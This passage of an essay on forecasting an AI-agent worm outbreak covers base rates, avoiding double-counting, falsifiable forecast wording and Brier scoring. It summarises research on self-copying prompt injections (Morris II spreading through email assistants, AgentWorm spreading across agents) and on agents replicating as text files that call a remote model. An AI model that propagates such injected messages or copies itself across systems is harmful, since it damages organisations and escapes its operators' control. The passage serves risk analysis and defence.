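Several laboratory results suggest that an outbreak is more likely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes later tests of Morris II, the self-copying message for email assistants. Over a chain of 20 steps, the message copied itself and did its harm nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but success fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are old, and the researchers built the email system themselves. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports an attack that spread through several agents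 on a much larger and more realistic system. In the June test of an AI-driven worm, Guan and colleagues found that single copies often failed to break in, but the worm kept spreading because other copies made further attempts.

These results would be fairly likely even if no outbreak were coming, since researchers also demonstrated attacks on phones and cars that never turned into major worms. If the results as a group are twice as likely when an outbreak is coming as when one isn't, the odds double to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

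Other evidence makes an outbreak less likely. OpenAI found self-copying injections in its own tests and trained a newer model to resist them. If quick fixes like this are only three-quarters as likely when an outbreak is coming as when one is not, the odds of an outbreak fall to 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27%.

A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. The demonstrations have a common cause, because they all exploit models that can be fooled or use models that have become good at hacking. Treating four of them as independent and doubling the odds for each would raise the probability from 20% to 80%. The starting figure already accounts for the absence of an outbreak so far, so that absence shouldn't lower the odds again. A forecaster who rated smartphones 9 because companies can repair models centrally has already counted much of the evidence about repairs.

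Halstead and Righetti used another check in their study of data-destroying worms. They estimated the risk once by breaking it into attackers' abilities, their willingness and the likely damage, and again by asking people directly for the overall risk. If two such estimates differ widely, at least one contains a mistake worth finding.

The details of a case should outweigh the historical record when they include a direct measurement of what the forecast depends on. For a worm, that is the number of other agents each compromised agent compromises. If investigators found an attack outside the laboratory in which that number was 2 and nobody could yet stop it, the history of Unix would hardly matter. AGI forecasts have reached a similar point, because measurements of what models can do, though imperfect, are far more informative than the number of years since 1956.

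Vivid or plentiful details don't by themselves justify departing from the historical record. The researchers who predicted phone worms in 2009 had detailed data on how infections could spread, but none on the barriers inside the phones. Kahneman's textbook team knew its own project in detail and still underestimated by years how long it would take. Before departing from the record, a forecaster should check how well people with similar details predicted earlier cases.

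### Writing a forecast that can fail

The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) reported that agents may be months away from replicating themselves across household devices. Worded that way, the prediction can't be proved wrong, because "may" allows for either outcome and "months" sets no deadline. The Anthropic researchers also forecast that small models would match a larger one by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, which is much easier to check.

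The worm forecast could read like this:

The main event forecast is that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, an attack that copies itself through AI agents, without a person choosing each target, will interrupt the work of organisations in at least ten countries, according to public reports by national cybersecurity agencies. Its probability is 27%. The next event forecast is that such an attack will spread between agents at two unrelated organisations, outside any test, by 31 December 2027. Its probability is 50%. The forecast is cancelled if, before the main event happens, the five most widely used agent products all start to require a person's approval before an agent that has read a stranger's text can send a message or run a program.

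The forecaster can learn from the next event a year before the main deadline. For example, the forecaster might raise the 27% to 44% if the event happened and lower it to 10% if it didn't. Those figures are consistent because they average 27%. If neither outcome would change the forecast, the event is a poor choice.

The last line names the disanalogy that would remove a cause of the outbreak. Control by a few companies was a barrier for phones, and it is a more plausible barrier here than model size. The largest models are hard to copy unnoticed, but *Personality self-replicators* points out that an agent such as OpenClaw can spread without copying a model, because it consists of a few text files and free software that uses a model running elsewhere. Its copies would depend more on outside resources, including whoever supplies the model.

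The forecaster has to publish this condition in advance and announce when it has been met. Otherwise it can become an excuse, because someone can find a difference between AI and Windows after any failed forecast. A narrow condition also helps avoid the scoring problem with Kennedy's nuclear forecast.

Even a precisely worded forecast may be impossible to settle. Halstead and Righetti tied their elite-exploit scenario to the result of an imagined study of hackers working alone and full-time. That is admirably precise, but unless someone runs the study, nobody will know for certain whether AI has reached that level. The worm forecast relies on public reports to avoid this problem, but it could miss an attack that victims keep quiet.

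Sarma and colleagues add that a probability alone may not help someone who has to make a decision. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. The forecaster could give two probabilities for the main event, one if governments require human approval for risky actions by agents and one if they don't. The difference would be an estimate of the rule's effect.

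One result can't show whether 27% was right, since events with a 27% chance should happen about a quarter of the time, but it can help to compare forecasters. A common score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If no outbreak comes by the end of 2028, a forecaster who said 27% scores 0.07 and one who stopped at 81% scores 0.66. If an outbreak does come, they score 0.53 and 0.04.

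Forecasting scores are informative only over many questions, so Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI events 6 to 24 months away. They describe an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.
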